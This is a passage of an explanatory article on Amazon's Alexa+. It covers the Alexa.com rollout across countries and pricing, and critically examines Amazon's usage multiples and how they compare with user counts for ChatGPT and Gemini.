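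The devices Amazon introduced in the autumn changed where people might use Alexa+ more than what it could do. By late October, Amazon was selling a new Echo Dot and the Echo Time, a bedside alarm clock, both of which work with Alexa+. Customers with older Echo devices did not need either one. The Bee recorders from the same month did more to take Alexa+ outside the home.

Amazon also announced Alexa+ tablets with the Google Play store, according to the German technology site ComputerBase. Its earlier tablets used Amazon's own, smaller app store. Owners of the new tablets can easily install ChatGPT or Gemini alongside Alexa+, so Amazon is less able to count on Alexa+ being the only convenient assistant on the device.

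### Alexa.com outside the United States

The website reached new countries more slowly than Alexa+ itself. Canadians could try Alexa+ from November 2025. In June 2026, everyone in the country got both the assistant and the website, according to an update to Amazon's Canadian launch article (Amazon, 2025).

| Country | Alexa.com available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 January 2026 | Early Access customers, then everyone from 4 February |
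| Canada | By 11 June 2026 | Everyone, with a limited free text chat for people without Prime |
| United Kingdom | 20 July 2026 | Early Access customers |
| Germany | 10 November 2026 | Early Access customers |
| Italy | 10 November 2026 | Early Access customers |

Canadians without Prime can also pay 27.99 Canadian dollars a month for unlimited use. The June release added French. Amazon says that Alexa+ understands regional words such as "dépanneur", the Quebec term for a convenience store, and that people can switch between French and English during a conversation. Switching should help families who use both languages at home, since they no longer have to pick one for a speaker.

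Outside services are less complete. Alexa+ can hold a conversation in a new country, but it needs local companies to connect their services before it can do much there. In June, Canadians could book restaurants through OpenTable, plan trips with Fodor's and hear news from the public broadcaster CBC, but Yelp, Uber Eats, Suno and TripAdvisor were still "coming soon".

More than half of British households already had a device with Alexa, according to Amazon. But the site was open only to people with Early Access, so owning a device was not enough to use it.

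Hüber's ComputerBase article *Alexa+ im Browser* describes a German version with much the same pages as the American one. Reminders that customers set in the browser also appear on their other devices.

Italian customers had been using Alexa+ since April, seven months before they got the website. Punto Informatico's *Alexa+ arriva nel browser in Italia, è online su alexa.com* includes a short test from the first day, in which the reviewer tried to upload some very small documents but the uploads never finished. He expected the fault to be temporary, but it affected one of the site's more useful features, since adding a file is much easier on a computer than on a speaker.

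Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan on 29 October. Early Access is free there, and Amazon plans to charge 3,000 yen a month after the general release, with no extra charge for Prime members, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). It is unclear whether the Japanese launch included Alexa.com. It may not have, because customers in the United States and Italy waited months for the site after Alexa+ arrived.

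### Twice the conversations, three times the purchases

Amazon has mostly described the success of Alexa+ by comparing it with the original Alexa:

| When | Amazon's comparison with the original Alexa |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter results, 2025 | Customers used Alexa+ four times more |
| From January 2026 | Twice as many conversations, three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests |
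| Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders | Customers talked to it twice as much and ordered three times as often |
| Canada, June 2026 | Twice as much use overall, 60% more use of smart-home features and five times as many recipe requests |

The first figure comes from Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?*, the letter comes from The Next Web, and the Canadian figures come from Amazon.

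These multiples mean little without the starting numbers, because a large multiple of a small number can still be a small increase. Suppose a family made 40 smart-home requests and one recipe request a week to the original Alexa. Five times as many recipe requests would add only four a week, while a 60% increase in smart-home requests would add 24.

The tripling of purchases is also hard to judge, because Amazon has not published the starting number. People had bought little through the original Alexa. If two in every hundred homes placed one order a year, tripling that would produce only six orders, though Amazon may have started from a much higher number. It also has not shown how many of the orders were new. Someone who orders detergent through an Echo instead of a phone adds to the count without buying more detergent.

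A rise in conversations can include failed requests. If Amazon counted each of Tuohy's dozen or so attempts to run her bathroom fan for 15 minutes as a separate conversation, her trouble with the fan would have appeared as heavier use. Amazon has not explained how it counts repeated requests or where one conversation ends and the next begins.

The first Alexa+ users were also probably more interested in AI than other Echo owners, and more willing to try new things with the assistant, because they had to ask for access. Amazon later upgraded many Prime members automatically.

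This could explain why Amazon's figure fell from four times the use to twice. Suppose 100 owners each make ten requests a day to the original Alexa. Twenty of them volunteer for Alexa+ and start making 40 requests a day, so Amazon can report a fourfold increase. It then upgrades the other 80, who make 15. All 100 now average 20 requests a day, twice the original number, even though the volunteers still make 40. A simpler possible explanation is that Amazon measured "use" in one case and "conversations" in the other.

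The bias is worse if Amazon compared Alexa+ users with people who still had the original Alexa, because those who volunteered for the upgrade may already have talked to their Echo more than other owners did. Jassy's wording suggests that Amazon instead compared customers with their own earlier habits. That avoids the problem, but novelty can still raise the numbers for the first few weeks. A better test would offer Alexa+ to a random half of a group of owners and compare the two halves several months later.

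Android Authority took the growth in conversations and orders as a sign that Amazon's investment was already paying off. That may be true of orders, if customers are buying things they would otherwise have bought elsewhere, but more conversations alone only add to Amazon's costs.

### Devices, weekly users and monthly users

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total, presumably most of them on ChatGPT. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Amazon's largest published figure, more than 600 million Alexa devices, can't be compared directly with its rivals' figures because it counts devices rather than people.

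A hypothetical family of three has bought five Echo speakers over the years, one of which has broken. The father talks to Alexa every day, the mother about once a month, and their son never does. That makes five devices sold, but only two monthly users and, in most weeks, one weekly user. If the parents share an account, Amazon has to tell their voices apart to count them as two users.

OpenAI's and Google's figures also cover different periods, since OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly ones. A company's monthly total cannot be smaller than its weekly one, so OpenAI must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users. That puts it ahead of the Gemini app if the two companies identify users in similar ways, probably by more than the published numbers suggest.

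Amazon has not published a weekly or monthly user count for Alexa+. The nearest figure is the "tens of millions" of people who had joined Early Access by February 2026. Even if that meant 99 million people, all using it every week, it would have been less than a tenth of OpenAI's total. The number has probably grown since the general release.

Amazon has not published visitor numbers for Alexa.com, and there seem to be no public estimates from independent firms. Traffic figures would be especially useful because Amazon's usage multiples combine the website with speakers, televisions and phones. Those multiples could rise because people use Alexa+ more on other devices, even if hardly anyone opens it in a browser.

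ChatGPT's lead also matters less for controlling a home, where Amazon's closest rivals are Google and Apple. Google's home products already use Gemini, one of the leading models Google develops itself, while Amazon partly depends on Anthropic's models.

Apple's arrangement is closer to Amazon's, with its new Siri based on Google's Gemini. According to The Decoder, Apple can also make smaller models from Gemini, much as Amazon can from Claude. Apple's main advantage over Amazon is the iPhone, which people carry with them and which already holds their messages, calendars and photos.

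Reviews of Alexa+ are little help in ranking the three assistants in the home. Consumer Reports, for example, compared Alexa+ with the older Siri, using a single curtain. A fair comparison would test all three with the same lamps, locks and spoken requests, and repeat each request enough times to catch occasional failures.
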